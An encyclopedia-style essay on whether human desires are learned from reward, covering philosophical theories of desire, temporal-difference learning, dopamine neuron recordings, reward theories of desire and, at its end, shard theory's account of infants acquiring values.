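# Are desires learned from reward? Innate motives, reinforcement and the origins of wanting

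## What desires, rewards and innate motivation are

A desire is a state of mind in which someone wants something, such as a cup of tea or an end to injustice. People with a desire tend to act to get what they want, enjoy the thought of it and keep thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about which of these tendencies makes the state a desire. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists study the related question of how animals and machines come to pursue some things and avoid others, and many of their theories describe learning from reward. How far people's desires are learned from past reward depends on what a desire is, and on how much must be in place before anyone can learn from reward.

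The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes Ben, who wants the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, to succeed. Suppose he gets thirsty at a game. His two desires seem to have very different histories. He must have acquired his wish for the team's success during his life, perhaps from a parent or a home town, because no gene could have specified the Blue Jackets. But it seems nobody had to teach him to want water. The encyclopedia lists hydration, along with pleasure, hugs and nutrition, among the things people perhaps desire innately. That caution is warranted, because young rats have to learn to look for water.

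The question of where Ben's desires came from combines three questions. The first is what a desire is, whether a disposition to act, a disposition to feel pleasure, or a judgement that something is good. The second is how someone who already wants some things comes to want a new thing for its own sake. The third is what is there before any learning has happened. Answering one does not answer the others. For example, finding the cells that drive learning in a monkey does not by itself show that the monkey's wants consist in the activity of those cells, and defining desire as a disposition to act leaves open whether infants have any such dispositions at birth.

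### Kinds of desire

An intrinsic desire is a desire for something at least partly for its own sake. A father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise, still has an intrinsic desire. An instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means to something else, as when Ben wants to get past the people in his row to reach the drinking fountain.

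Philosophers also recognise realizer desires, which are easy to confuse with instrumental ones. Someone with an intrinsic desire to be tolerant may want not to yell at a drunk outside their window tonight. Keeping quiet is one way of being tolerant, so it satisfies the intrinsic desire directly rather than being a means to tolerance later.

Ben still wants Columbus to win while he is asleep. This is a standing desire, one that a person has even while it has no effect. An occurrent desire is one that is active now, though the person may not act on it. A man who gets up to make breakfast while thinking longingly of bed has an occurrent desire to stay in bed. Some philosophers hold that only occurrent desires are real and that a standing desire is merely a disposition to produce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that standing desires help explain what people notice. A new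 tin of tea on a kitchen counter catches a tea-drinker's eye because she already wanted to know what tea was available. If only occurrent desires are real, then a sleeping newborn has no desires, and the most that could be innate is a readiness to form them.

The origin of instrumental and realizer desires is fairly uncontroversial. A person wants one thing, believes that another would lead to it or be an instance of it, and so comes to want the second thing too. The origin of intrinsic desires is harder to explain, because by definition they do not rest wholly on such a belief. One proposal, which the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, is that they form by association. For example, a baby intrinsically desires a dry bottom and a full stomach, and its mother's presence regularly comes before both. The baby may notice the connection and want her presence as a means.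 Even if it doesn't notice, repeated satisfaction will tend to make it want her presence for its own sake. The two desires look the same to an observer as long as she keeps bringing milk.

### What could be there before learning

An innate motivational prior is anything present before learning that biases what an agent comes to want. There are three kinds, and two people can disagree about whether desires are innate while each is thinking of a different kind.

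An innate standing desire has the strictest requirements of any kind of innate motivation. An infant with an innate desire for gentle touch would want touch specifically, before experiencing what it feels like or what it leads to.

An innate reward signal requires less. A reward signal is the quantity that drives a learning update, strengthening or weakening the behaviour or valuation that preceded it. When an infant tastes sugar, for example, the signal strengthens whatever led to the taste. Only this response has to be innate, and the infant need not already want sugar or know that it exists. A primary reinforcer is something that produces a reward signal without any learning about it. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) gives high-calorie food, sexual activity and bodily harm as the typical cases. A secondary reinforcer, such as a $20 bill, comes to produce a reward signal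 by association with a primary one.

Innate learning biases make some things easier to learn than others. Suppose infants look at faces longer than at other shapes. They would then learn how people can be useful to them sooner than they learn how objects can, and might come to want company early, even if seeing a face produced no reward signal.

Much innate behaviour fits none of these categories. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas describes chickens that keep pecking at a feeder over hundreds of trials although it never dispenses a seed. The pecking is an unlearned response to a stimulus, and its results barely change it. The behaviour alone is not enough to conclude that the chickens want anything from the feeder.

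Thirst shows that an animal can have a bodily signal of need without the corresponding desire. *The Acquisition of an Appetite* reports experiments on rats of about weaning age. A rat's body is sensitive to dehydration from very soon after birth, yet dehydrated weanlings do not seek water as older rats do. When the experimenters prevented early experience of dehydration, water-seeking took longer to develop. A single pairing of water with dehydration could be enough to establish water-seeking.

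The experiment is strong evidence against an innate desire for water, at least in rats. It is weaker evidence against an innate desire for relief, because an animal might want the discomfort to stop without knowing that water would stop it. On the most widely held philosophical theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. A weanling with no beliefs about what would help could therefore desire relief and still do nothing. So the experiment cannot settle what is innate without an account of what a desire is.

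The young rat plausibly has a negative thirst signal that falls when it drinks. *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* reports that mice avoided the activation of AGRP neurons, brain cells that promote hunger, and learned to prefer flavours and places associated with the inhibition of those cells. Activating neurons that promote thirst also taught the mice avoidance. On this picture, the fall in the thirst signal during drinking builds up a liking for the cues that accompany it. These results don't show that the signal is innate. But rats are sensitive to dehydration early in life, and the natural reading of the findings together is that the reward signal is innate and the animal uses it to acquire a desire for water very quickly. The speed might also point to a learning bias, which could be tested by checking whether rats associate dehydration just as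 quickly with an arbitrary cue that precedes relief.

So one can consistently accept an innate signal and deny the matching innate desire. Other combinations are also consistent. A psychological hedonist, who thinks that people intrinsically desire only pleasure, accepts only one innate standing desire. Someone who thinks newborns are general-purpose learners accepts a few reward signals but denies the biases, and so holds that newborns could learn to connect any sight or sound with food as easily as any other. Someone could also doubt that innate signals much influence adult motivation, but grant that biases make some ambitions far more likely than others.

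### How learning from reward works

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn what to do by acting and receiving reward, without being told the right action. The agent is whatever does the learning, which can be an animal, a program or one component of a larger system. At each moment it is in some state, meaning the situation as far as the agent can register it. It takes an action, the situation changes, and it receives a number called the reward signal, which may be zero or negative. The reward function is the rule that determines the reward signal for each state or event. In the standard formulation, the agent's objective is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run.

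That objective creates a difficulty, because the action that pays best now may lead somewhere bad. The agent therefore needs a value function, a learned estimate of the total future reward to expect from a given state. Written out, the value of a state s is

V(s) = the expected sum of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives as r₃ adds only 0.81.

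Reward and value are technical terms here. A reward is a quantity, not the juice or money that the word would ordinarily refer to, and value has no moral sense. An action can have high value without being rewarding. In Haas's example, drinking a cup of coffee may be rewarding while grinding the beans almost certainly is not, yet grinding has high expected value because it is a step toward the coffee.

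Agents can arrive at such estimates in two ways. In model-free learning, an agent stores how rewarding its past actions have been. In model-based learning, it stores how the world works and uses that to calculate the value of each action, as a chess player does when thinking several moves ahead. For example, Ben has often used the fountain at the top of the stairs, and tonight he hears that it is broken. If he relied only on model-based learning, he would go elsewhere at once. If he relied only on model-free learning, he would climb the stairs anyway, and keep doing so at later games until enough visits without water had lowered the stored value. Researchers use this contrast to distinguish habit from goal-directed choice in people and animals.

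Engineers write the reward function for a learning system they build, but nobody wrote one for Ben. The psychologists Juechems and Summerfield, whom Haas cites, call this the paradox of reward. An animal doesn't receive points for each action, as a player does in a video game. It has only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, which it must somehow turn into reward. Much of the disagreement about learned desire is about how that conversion happens.

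### The temporal-difference rule

Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology in the early 1980s, corrects each prediction against the next one instead of waiting for the outcome. Haas borrows Sutton's example of a weather forecaster. On Monday the forecaster predicts a 90% chance of rain for Saturday, and on Tuesday a 60% chance. The forecaster can then lower the Monday estimate without waiting for Saturday.

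Suppose the learner passes from state s to the next state s′ and receives reward r on the way. Then

error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the reward the learner expected, and r + γV(s′) is the reward it got plus the discounted value of the state it reached. The difference, r + γV(s′) − V(s), is the reward prediction error. To learn, the learner multiplies this error by a learning rate between 0 and 1 and adds the product to V(s).

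Let an animal hear a tone and then receive food worth 1. Nothing else happens in the trial, so the state after the food has a value of 0 and γ makes no difference. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first three pairings go like this:

| Pairing | Value of tone before | Error | Value of tone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The value rises towards 1 while the error halves each time, so the animal learns less and less from the same food. If no food comes on the fourth trial, the error is 0 − 0.875, or −0.875, and the value of the tone drops to about 0.44.

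Suppose a light now comes on before the tone, and γ is 1 for simplicity. No food follows the light directly, but the light leads to a tone with a value of 0.875. The error at that step is therefore 0 + 0.875 − 0, and after one trial the light has a value of about 0.44. The tone has acted as a secondary reinforcer. A theory that starts from a few primary reinforcers needs much longer chains of this kind to explain a desire for something like ice hockey.

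Animals seem to learn from errors in their predictions, not from reward as such. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes an effect called blocking. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food follows the pair just as reliably, but the rat behaves as if the sound predicted nothing. If reward alone caused learning, the rat should have learned to associate the sound with food. According to the rule, the rat learns nothing about the sound because the light already fully predicts the food, so the error is zero.

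The rule takes the food's value, r, as given and passes it back to whatever predicts the food. Something else has to make the food worth 1.

### The dopamine recordings

Philosophers of mind came to take this mathematics seriously because of a series of recordings from single cells in the midbrains of monkeys. These cells release the chemical messenger dopamine into brain areas involved in motivation and action. Researchers already connected them with reward, partly because rats will press a bar to stimulate these pathways electrically, often in preference to food or sex.

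In one task that Schultz and colleagues describe, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons now fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, their firing fell well below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light, with no other cue to mark the time.

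The three results match the three cases of the rule. Unpredicted juice gives a positive error, expected juice gives none, and the absence of expected juice gives a negative one. If the neurons had simply registered juice, they would have kept firing at it even when it was expected. In *Responses of monkey dopamine neurons to reward and conditioned stimuli*, Schultz, Apicella and Ljungberg (1993) trained monkeys on a series of increasingly difficult tasks. When a new light one second earlier showed which of two levers would deliver juice, the response moved again, to that light, much as value moves from tone to light in the worked example.

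The fit is not perfect. In the work that the 1997 article reviews, between 55 and 80% of the neurons gave the typical responses, and in the 1993 experiments 25% of 76 neurons responded briefly while the monkeys were learning each new task. The neurons also fired at novel stimuli that made the animal turn and look, though this usually faded after a few presentations. They did not distinguish a piece of apple from a drop of juice, and a puff of air on the hand or salt water in the mouth did not set off the same bursts. Both results are roughly what we would expect from a general measure of "better than expected".

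Sutton and Barto based their algorithm on the behaviour of learning animals, years before anyone compared it with these cells. The match gave philosophers a possible brain mechanism for the theory that desires are states of the reward-learning system. Later experimenters disputed the original interpretation of the signal, for example in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, a study of rats. Even if that interpretation is right, the recordings do not explain why juice excited the neurons from the start. They also do not show whether a monkey that has learned what the light means wants the light, or just wants juice and knows that it is coming.

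### The main positions

Philosophers and scientists have answered the questions about Ben in at least eight ways:

- To desire something for its own sake is for the brain's reward-learning system to treat it as a reward.
- People start with a few simple rewards, and learning builds most of their other desires out of those.
- Innate motives do more than get learning started, and continue to shape what people want for the rest of their lives.
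- A person's goals, including sophisticated ones that nobody has at birth, determine what counts as reward for that person.
- Reward signals are evidence about how valuable things are, and what the mind pursues is the value and not the signal.
- Desires come from pleasure, either because pleasure is the only thing people want for itself or because wanting something consists in a disposition to enjoy it.
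- People can acquire an intrinsic desire by reasoning, for instance by concluding that they would want the thing if they were rational.
- A desire is a kind of expectation about one's own future, which a person acts to make true.

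## Desire as a state of the reward-learning system

Suppose Ben wants to go to the rink. According to reward theories of desire, he wants to go because the trip counts as a reward for the part of his brain that learns from rewards. This reverses a natural explanation, that the trip is a reward for him because he wants to go.

Fred Dretske took an early step in this direction in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). A hungry rat that gets food for pressing a bar starts to press it more often, while a rat that has just eaten its fill does not. Dretske held that desires, like the rat's hunger, determine which outcomes drive learning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he did not build a complete theory of desire on this idea. His student Timothy Schroeder did so in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly developed the theory in *In Praise of Desire* (2014).

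On their theory, someone intrinsically desires that P if they can represent P, in perception or thought, and their brain is organised so that representing P contributes to a positive learning signal. Aversions work the same way with a punishment signal. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, retells their example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer. Juan sees his partner approaching and takes a matching step back, and his partner smiles as the dance goes on smoothly. If Juan's brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, he desires the smile or whatever it signifies to him. Most plausibly, he wants his partner's approval for its own sake, and the smile is an instance of it.

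The learning signal lasts only a moment, but Juan still wants approval while he is asleep. Arpaly and Schroeder therefore identify his desire with the lasting organisation that makes the signal possible. Pober compares this to a light bulb with a switch. Representing approval flips the switch, the learning signal is the light, and the desire is the bulb, which remains when the light is off.

### The argument from a common cause

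Nobody learns what a desire is by studying learning signals, so the theory needs an argument. It goes roughly as follows:

1. People who desire something tend to act to get it, to take pleasure in it and to notice things connected with it.
2. A single structure in the brain, the dopamine-releasing reward system, causes all these tendencies.
3. Desires are whatever causes these tendencies.
4. The output of the reward system is a form of learning, and the action, pleasure and attention are its further effects.
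5. So a desire is a state of a reward-learning system, and something could have desires without showing the usual signs of them.

The claim that desires are whatever causes the familiar tendencies comes from treating desire as a natural kind, a category like water whose members share an underlying nature that scientists can discover. People could recognise water by its look and taste long before anyone knew it was H₂O. In a passage that Haas quotes, Schroeder and Arpaly likewise call states of the reward system the "unfamiliar essence" of desire. On this view, the everyday signs of desire help scientists find its underlying nature but do not define it.

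Pober traces this method to Paul Griffiths's 1997 book on emotion, where it gave a negative result. Griffiths argued that anger and other basic emotions have one kind of neural basis and that more sophisticated emotions have another. "Emotion" would then be like "jade", one word for two minerals, and psychology should stop using it. If action, pleasure and attention turned out to have several separate causes, "desire" would be in the same position.

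People who accept the common cause can still disagree about what it is. The philosopher Carolyn Morillo agreed that dopamine release is the origin of action, but she identified it with episodes of pleasure, and so took desires to be pleasures. Schroeder argues that pleasure is one of the effects of dopamine release, and he has some support from rats that still enjoy tastes after losing their reward systems. It is less clear why learning should be the essence of desire while movement is only an effect. By Schroeder's own account, a strong desire produces a strong reward signal, which both trains the animal and moves it by acting powerfully on the motor striatum, a brain region involved in movement. Brain recordings can show that the signal does both, but treating one as essential to desire requires a further argument.

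One argument for treating desire as a state of the reward-learning system is that a desire can keep its strength while its effects on action vary. A father who is half asleep will do less for his daughter than he would at noon, but he wants her to do well just as much. If the strength of his desire were the strength of his disposition to act, it would fall as he got sleepier. If it is the amount of learning that the desire's satisfaction would cause, it can stay the same.

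Leonard Katz, who reviewed Schroeder's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews in 2005, pointed out that Schroeder oddly ends up treating even the desire for food as merely instrumental. Because this desire comes and goes with appetite, Schroeder takes it to serve a standing, unconscious desire to keep blood sugar and similar quantities at the levels the body maintains. Katz doubts that a hungry child reaching for a roll wants only this for its own sake.

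By the same reasoning, the young rats that became dehydrated but did not look for water may already have had an intrinsic desire for enough water in the body, and lacked only the knowledge of how to satisfy it. If an animal desires whatever its brain treats as a reward, then a newborn has an innate desire for every primary reinforcer that it can represent. An innate reward signal would then nearly always come with an innate desire.

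### Radioman and the creature that only learns

The philosopher Warren Quinn (1993) imagined Radioman, who is disposed to turn on every radio he comes across, but gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it. If desires were dispositions to act, he would desire to turn on radios, which seems wrong. In a similar example from Dennis Stampe, a nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and the belief itself makes him serve that way, but he doesn't want to double fault. The reward theory gives the intuitive answer in both cases, because neither story includes a learning signal that favours the outcome.

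Suppose, though, that a radio coming on did produce a positive learning signal in Radioman. Pober raises a case like this in a note and leaves it open. According to the reward theory, this Radioman desires that radios be on. Because of the signal, he would also learn which shops have radios and which streets lead to them, and he would gradually stop trying sets that never work. This is much closer to wanting than a tic is. But he still takes no pleasure in radios being on and sees no point in it. Anyone who found Quinn's original case convincing for those reasons should say that the new Radioman has no desire either. Radioman is therefore better evidence against action-based theories than for the reward theory.

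The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case, a creature that by its nature cannot move or feel. If representing a sunny day drives the right kind of learning in this creature, then on the reward theory it desires sunny days. Critics find this hard to believe, since the creature would not feel good about sunshine or bad about clouds, and would have no tendency to do anything about the weather.

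A defender can answer that steam is water although nobody can swim in it. But steam counts as water because it shares the structure that explains how liquid water behaves. Whether the motionless creature shares what explains human wanting depends on whether learning alone explains it, or learning together with its connections to movement and feeling. The common-cause argument does not settle this. It is also unclear what the creature would learn, since it has no actions for reward to strengthen. Reward could change only its predictions, or perhaps the course of its thoughts.

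### Received reward or expected reward

Pober agrees with Arpaly and Schroeder that desires are states of the reward system, but thinks they chose the wrong states. Pober describes the system as constantly computing how much reward is arriving now and how much to expect next. Pober identifies desires with states of the part that predicts reward, rather than the part that registers received reward, as Arpaly and Schroeder do.

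Two examples motivate the change. Marge has never tasted frog legs and finds the thought of them disgusting. She tries some at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host, and loves them. Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child. He buys one and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. If desires are states of the received-reward system, Marge wanted frog legs all along, and Homer had not wanted a Milky Way since childhood. Pober finds it more natural to say that Marge acquired a new desire at the party and that Homer really did want the Milky Way.

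Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that people often do not know exactly what they want. Perhaps Marge always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Homer may have wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar would provide it. Pober grants that this is possible but bases the main argument on timing instead.

People act on a desire before they get what they want. The received-reward system can respond to a Milky Way only once it arrives, which is too late to make Homer unwrap the bar. The expected-reward system responds as soon as he sees the wrapper, so his occurrent desire must be activity in that system. Pober takes an occurrent desire to be a standing desire that has become active, and therefore concludes that standing desires belong to the expected-reward system too.

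In its final form, the theory is that to desire P is to expect, via the reward system, that P will be rewarding. A standing desire for P is the system's readiness to produce a learning signal in response to cues for P. The expectation has to come from the reward system because a mere belief that something will be nice is not a desire. On this theory, the monkeys whose dopamine neurons came to fire at a light want the juice, and the light is only a cue for it.

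The weakest step in the timing argument is the one from occurrent to standing desires. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that a standing desire is a separate state that causes occurrent desires. Under the temporal-difference rule, past rewards set expectations, so Homer's mouth waters now because Milky Ways tasted good to him before. His standing desire would then be an indirect cause of his action. Marge is a better case for Pober. Her supposed desire for frog legs had never had any effect before the party, and it would be strange to identify such a desire by looking for the causes of action, pleasure and attention.

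#### Can a desire be a prediction?

Arpaly and Schroeder considered identifying desires with expected reward but rejected the idea because predictions can be true or false and desires can't. If Ben wants Columbus to win and they lose, he is disappointed but not mistaken. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while desires are satisfied when the world fits them. The received-reward system's response can't be false, because it determines how much reward the animal gets.

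Drawing on the philosopher Bence Nanay, Pober replies that beliefs and desires differ in how people should use them, not in what they represent. Someone might both believe and desire that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. The belief and the desire have the same content, which is true if the sun shines. The person should give up the belief if the morning is overcast, whereas the desire would give them a reason to use a machine that controlled the weather, if they had one. A desire can therefore have the content of a prediction, as long as the person does not treat it as a predictive belief.

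This answers the objection as Arpaly and Schroeder state it, but it creates another problem. The reward system does revise its predictions somewhat as people revise beliefs. After one bite, the prediction error lowers the value that Homer's brain assigns to Milky Ways. So the state that Pober calls a desire both guides action and adjusts to fit the world. Philosophers call states with both directions of fit "besires", and disagree about whether any exist. Pober could accept that desires are like this, since people often stop wanting things that disappoint them. But then the way people use a state would no longer cleanly separate desires from beliefs.

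#### Addiction and newborns

Whether desires are states of received or expected reward affects how much to blame people with addictions. Pober interprets work by the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson as showing that addiction makes the reward system overestimate how much reward a drug will bring. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that this adds a motivational force beyond the person's desire for the drug, and that people with addictions are less blameworthy as a result. If desires are states of expected reward, the extra force is part of the desire and their argument fails, although there may be other reasons to blame people with addictions less.

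The choice of theory matters at least as much for which desires can be innate. In Pober's theory, a desire for P requires a cue that the brain already associates with P. Animals generally have to learn such associations, so almost every desire depends on some learning. A dehydrated young rat would not desire water until it had experienced something that predicts the relief of drinking. In Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, the same rat with the same innate signal could have a desire from the start.

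### Values that steer choice

Haas defends the broader theory that desiring P is attributing reward or expected value to P, consciously or not. Including expected value lets the theory cover instrumental desires, such as wanting to grind coffee beans, while Arpaly and Schroeder's definition covers only intrinsic desires.

Haas (2023) argues in *The Evaluative Mind* that people's minds attribute value to almost everything and use it to select what to perceive, remember and do. For example, when experimenters show a different picture to each eye, people see the two pictures alternately, and the picture associated with reward tends to dominate. People also remember to do a planned task more reliably when they will be paid for it. But if value affects all of this, it is hard to see how attributing value to something could be enough for desiring it. Someone who sees a face before a house because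 the face was rewarded earlier did not necessarily want to see the face. Haas suggests that philosophers may eventually replace the concept of desire with reward and expected value, which would avoid this problem by giving up trying to define desire.

Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist, calls a related view valuationism. According to *Beyond Deliberation* (2026), a conference abstract, Sripada's 2025 article on the subject argues that people act on representations of value that they consult at each decision, and that their intentions explain little. The abstract describes a woman who decides on a career and finds months later that the plan no longer moves her, though she has not reconsidered it or learned anything decisive. A valuationist can say that the value she attached to the career changed in memory while she was not deliberating. *Beyond Deliberation* objects that intentions,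 unlike values, can rule out options that conflict with a commitment before the person works out what those options are worth, even if she would have valued them highly.

In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) describes a reward function that specifies the agent's intrinsic aims, such as food and safety, and how much each matters. Learned values add up different kinds of reward, so the agent can compare a meal with a sum of money or an evening with friends on a single scale. In brain-imaging studies, activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex increases with the expected value of many different goods, and it predicts how people trade them off. On this account, learned values steer choices, but what the agent wants for its own sake depends on the reward function, so Sripada's view of intrinsic desire is closer to Schroeder's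 than to Pober's.

The neuroscientists Hayden and Niv consider the alternative that the brain does not represent value on a common scale. Policy gradient methods, a class of reinforcement learning algorithms, adjust how likely the agent is to take each action without estimating what the action is worth. An agent trained this way to play rock, paper, scissors would give each move a weight of one third. The weights set how often it makes each move and do not measure how good the move is.

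Sripada replies that the agent adjusts these weights according to the total reward that follows its actions, so a common scale still operates during learning. This seems right, but Sripada thereby concedes that an agent can choose well without representing value when it chooses. Such an agent's desires would have to be found in the weights, or in the rewards that shaped them, because no representations of value steer its decisions.

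In slides for the talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada considers a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. The fan can't have been born with a desire specifically about the Lions, but he has an innate basis for becoming attached to things, including his enjoyment of time with his father and friends and of displays of athleticism. Through this basis, the team itself comes to produce reward signals.

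Sripada argues that learning from reward cannot change the basis, because the basis sets the standard for successful learning. For example, if an agent's reward function ranks cheese above grapes, and the agent knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it will never choose actions that promote grapes over ones that promote cheese. Adding a higher-level reward function that selects among lower-level ones only moves the problem up a level. Sripada concludes that such agents are not truly responsible for what they do, but leaves open whether people are such agents. If they are, a fan's learned love of the team always rests on aims that were not learned from reward.

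### The options that come to mind

An agent can learn the value of only those options it distinguishes. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that the way someone divides up the possibilities is therefore part of what they value. Aronowitz imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Her feelings, speech and choices are secular, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she asked whether to have something spicy, she might eat something else. A theory that locates values only in reward signals implies that Masha has secular values and an old habit of thought. Aronowitz thinks she is ambivalent and still partly values her old way of life.

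Aronowitz's argument begins with robots in a hedge maze. A robot that trims the hedges has to represent their height, while one that looks for the exit needs only a floor plan. The designer chose each map to suit the robot's reward function, so an observer could guess the robot's goal from its map, but the map only reflects the robot's values. The ways people divide up the world do not depend on their current rewards in this way, because they also come from culture, language and personal history. For example, French speakers tend to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction, and German speakers often do not. In an experiment Aronowitz describes, French speakers watching videos were also more likely to report that a new event had begun at such a turn. Aronowitz concludes that these divisions carry information about people's values that their current rewards do not, and that the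 best explanation is that the divisions are part of valuing.

The experiment is good evidence that people's divisions have sources other than current reward, but much weaker evidence that the divisions are values, because someone who sees a turn as the start of a new event need not care about turns. Aronowitz also knows of no experiment on whether people's abandoned values survive in how they divide their options. One could ask Masha to plan her meals by spiciness for a month. If she drops the old question without reluctance, it was probably just a habit. If she feels uneasy, she may well be ambivalent, but a defender of the reward theory could say that her unease shows that the old rules still affect her reward system.

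Another of Aronowitz's cases bears on whether all values come from reward. Zaid doesn't care about birds, but he spends a lot of time planning with his brother, who knows all about them. Out of habit, Zaid starts to draw the distinctions a bird-lover would. Aronowitz thinks this gives him some reason to start caring about birds explicitly, to make his values coherent. If drawing these distinctions is already a way of valuing birds, Zaid has learned a value without ever finding birds rewarding.

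### The dispute over dopamine

Schroeder locates the reward system in a circuit that includes the basal ganglia, which are involved in selecting actions, and two groups of dopamine cells in the midbrain. In his 2005 review, Katz objected that dopamine signals carry information about novelty and uncertainty as well as reward. Also, 14% of midbrain dopamine neurons fire in response to unpleasant stimuli such as pain, at least while the animal seems to have some chance of controlling them. Katz thought the signals represent opportunity or challenge more than the satisfaction of desires.

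Huijeong Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, challenged the theory that dopamine signals reward prediction errors. They proposed that when something important happens, such as the arrival of food, the animal learns which earlier events tend to precede it, and that dopamine marks the food as something whose causes are worth learning. When they gave mice drops of sugar water at random times, the dopamine response grew as the mice got used to the drops, which should not happen if dopamine signals prediction errors. The rat study *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* also counts against the simplest version of the prediction-error theory. Artificially activating dopamine neurons helped rats to associate cues with later events, but did not make the cues valuable.

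Defenders of prediction errors also have experimental evidence. Lechen Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, trained mice to expect a reward after an odour, then added extra rewards between trials. The dopamine response to the odour and the mice's anticipatory licking both fell when the extra rewards came without warning, but neither changed when another cue signalled them. A temporal-difference model predicted this difference, provided that it represented the waiting time between trials suitably, but the backward-looking model did not.

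Jeong and colleagues reject prediction errors as the explanation of the dopamine signal, so Pober is too optimistic in considering the prediction-error model safe. Pober mentions their paper but considers the model safe because nobody has challenged the idea that the brain processes and predicts reward. Still, much of the reward theory could be true even if Jeong and colleagues are right. Dretske's idea requires only that something in the animal determines which events drive learning, and even on the backward-looking account, food has to matter to a mouse before the mouse looks for its causes. Pober's theory requires expectations of reward that can move the animal, but these could be outside the dopamine system. Haas says explicitly that her framework does not depend on the brain directly implementing reinforcement learning.

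Arpaly and Schroeder's theory is more vulnerable. If dopamine only marks events as worth learning about, including some painful ones, then it cannot by itself distinguish a desire from an aversion. They could instead identify desire with whatever system learns from reward. But their main argument was that one known circuit causes action, pleasure and attention, so they would have to show that the newly identified system causes all three as well. If several systems produce these effects between them, then by the natural-kind method "desire" might turn out to name several different things, as "jade" names two different minerals.

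## The view that most desires are learned from a few simple rewards

If learning can turn a means into an end, a newborn that wants only a few things for their own sake could grow into an adult who wants thousands. The usual example is Schroeder's, in which a baby comes to want its mother's presence for its own sake because she so often appears before it gets food and dry clothes.

A baby that wanted its mother only as a means to milk would stop wanting her if it came to believe that milk would arrive without her. Reward-based learning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, doesn't require a belief about whether she is needed for milk. Each feed strengthens the baby's response to whatever came just before it, which is usually the mother.

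It is harder to say when the new desire becomes intrinsic. In the temporal-difference rule, the mother's arrival could affect V, the learned estimate of future reward, or r, the reward itself. If it affects only V, the baby values her arrival as a predictor of milk, much as the trained monkey values the light. With the learning rate of 0.5 from the tone-and-food example, three feeds raise the value of her arrival from 0 to 0.875, and three visits without milk lower it to about 0.11. The desire becomes intrinsic when her presence itself counts as reward in r, so that being with her trains the baby even if nothing else follows.

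In the standard formulation, learning changes estimated value, V, but not the reward function. Arpaly and Schroeder locate desires in the system that registers received reward, so they need a further kind of learning that changes the reward function. The alternative is to relax the definition and say that the baby wants its mother for her own sake as long as it isn't thinking of milk. But then the monkey may also want the light for its own sake, as may any animal that responds to a reliable cue for food. Observing whether the baby still wants its mother after the milk stops for good would help to separate the two possibilities. But mothers also hold their babies, so if gentle touch is rewarding from birth, the mother's presence was never just a cue for milk.

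Still, some process like this looks unavoidable given how many things people like. An adult may be fond of one brand of chocolate, one stretch of river, one neighbour and several thousand other things just as specific. Nobody thinks there is a gene for each. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain's reward system might work, guesses that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. His numbers may be wrong, but it would be surprising if the innate circuitry needed the longer description.

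### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two AI researchers, gave the view a detailed recent form in 2022. They call it shard theory, and they developed it partly in the hope of giving AI systems values like people's. It rests on three assumptions:

1. Most of the brain's circuits acquire their content through learning. In the cortex, the local connections start out close to random.
2. The brain constantly learns to predict what its senses will register next. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, because the next sensation shows whether the prediction was right.
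3. The brain also does reinforcement learning, using crude reward circuits that the genes specify. Sugar on the tongue might set off one of them.

In Pope and Turner's main example, a baby with a pouch of juice gets some in its mouth. The sugar produces a reward signal, which strengthens whatever the baby had just done. After some repetition, the baby has a reflex to grab and drink any juice in front of it.

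Meanwhile, the baby has been learning to predict its surroundings, and can now represent juice that it cannot see. Suppose the pouch is behind the baby, and the baby happens to turn round. The sight of the juice triggers the old reflex, the baby drinks, and the reward strengthens turning round as well as grabbing. It strengthens turning specifically when the baby's model of the room puts the juice behind it. Repeated many times, this ties the baby's behaviour to its concept of juice, whereas before it was tied to the sight of juice.

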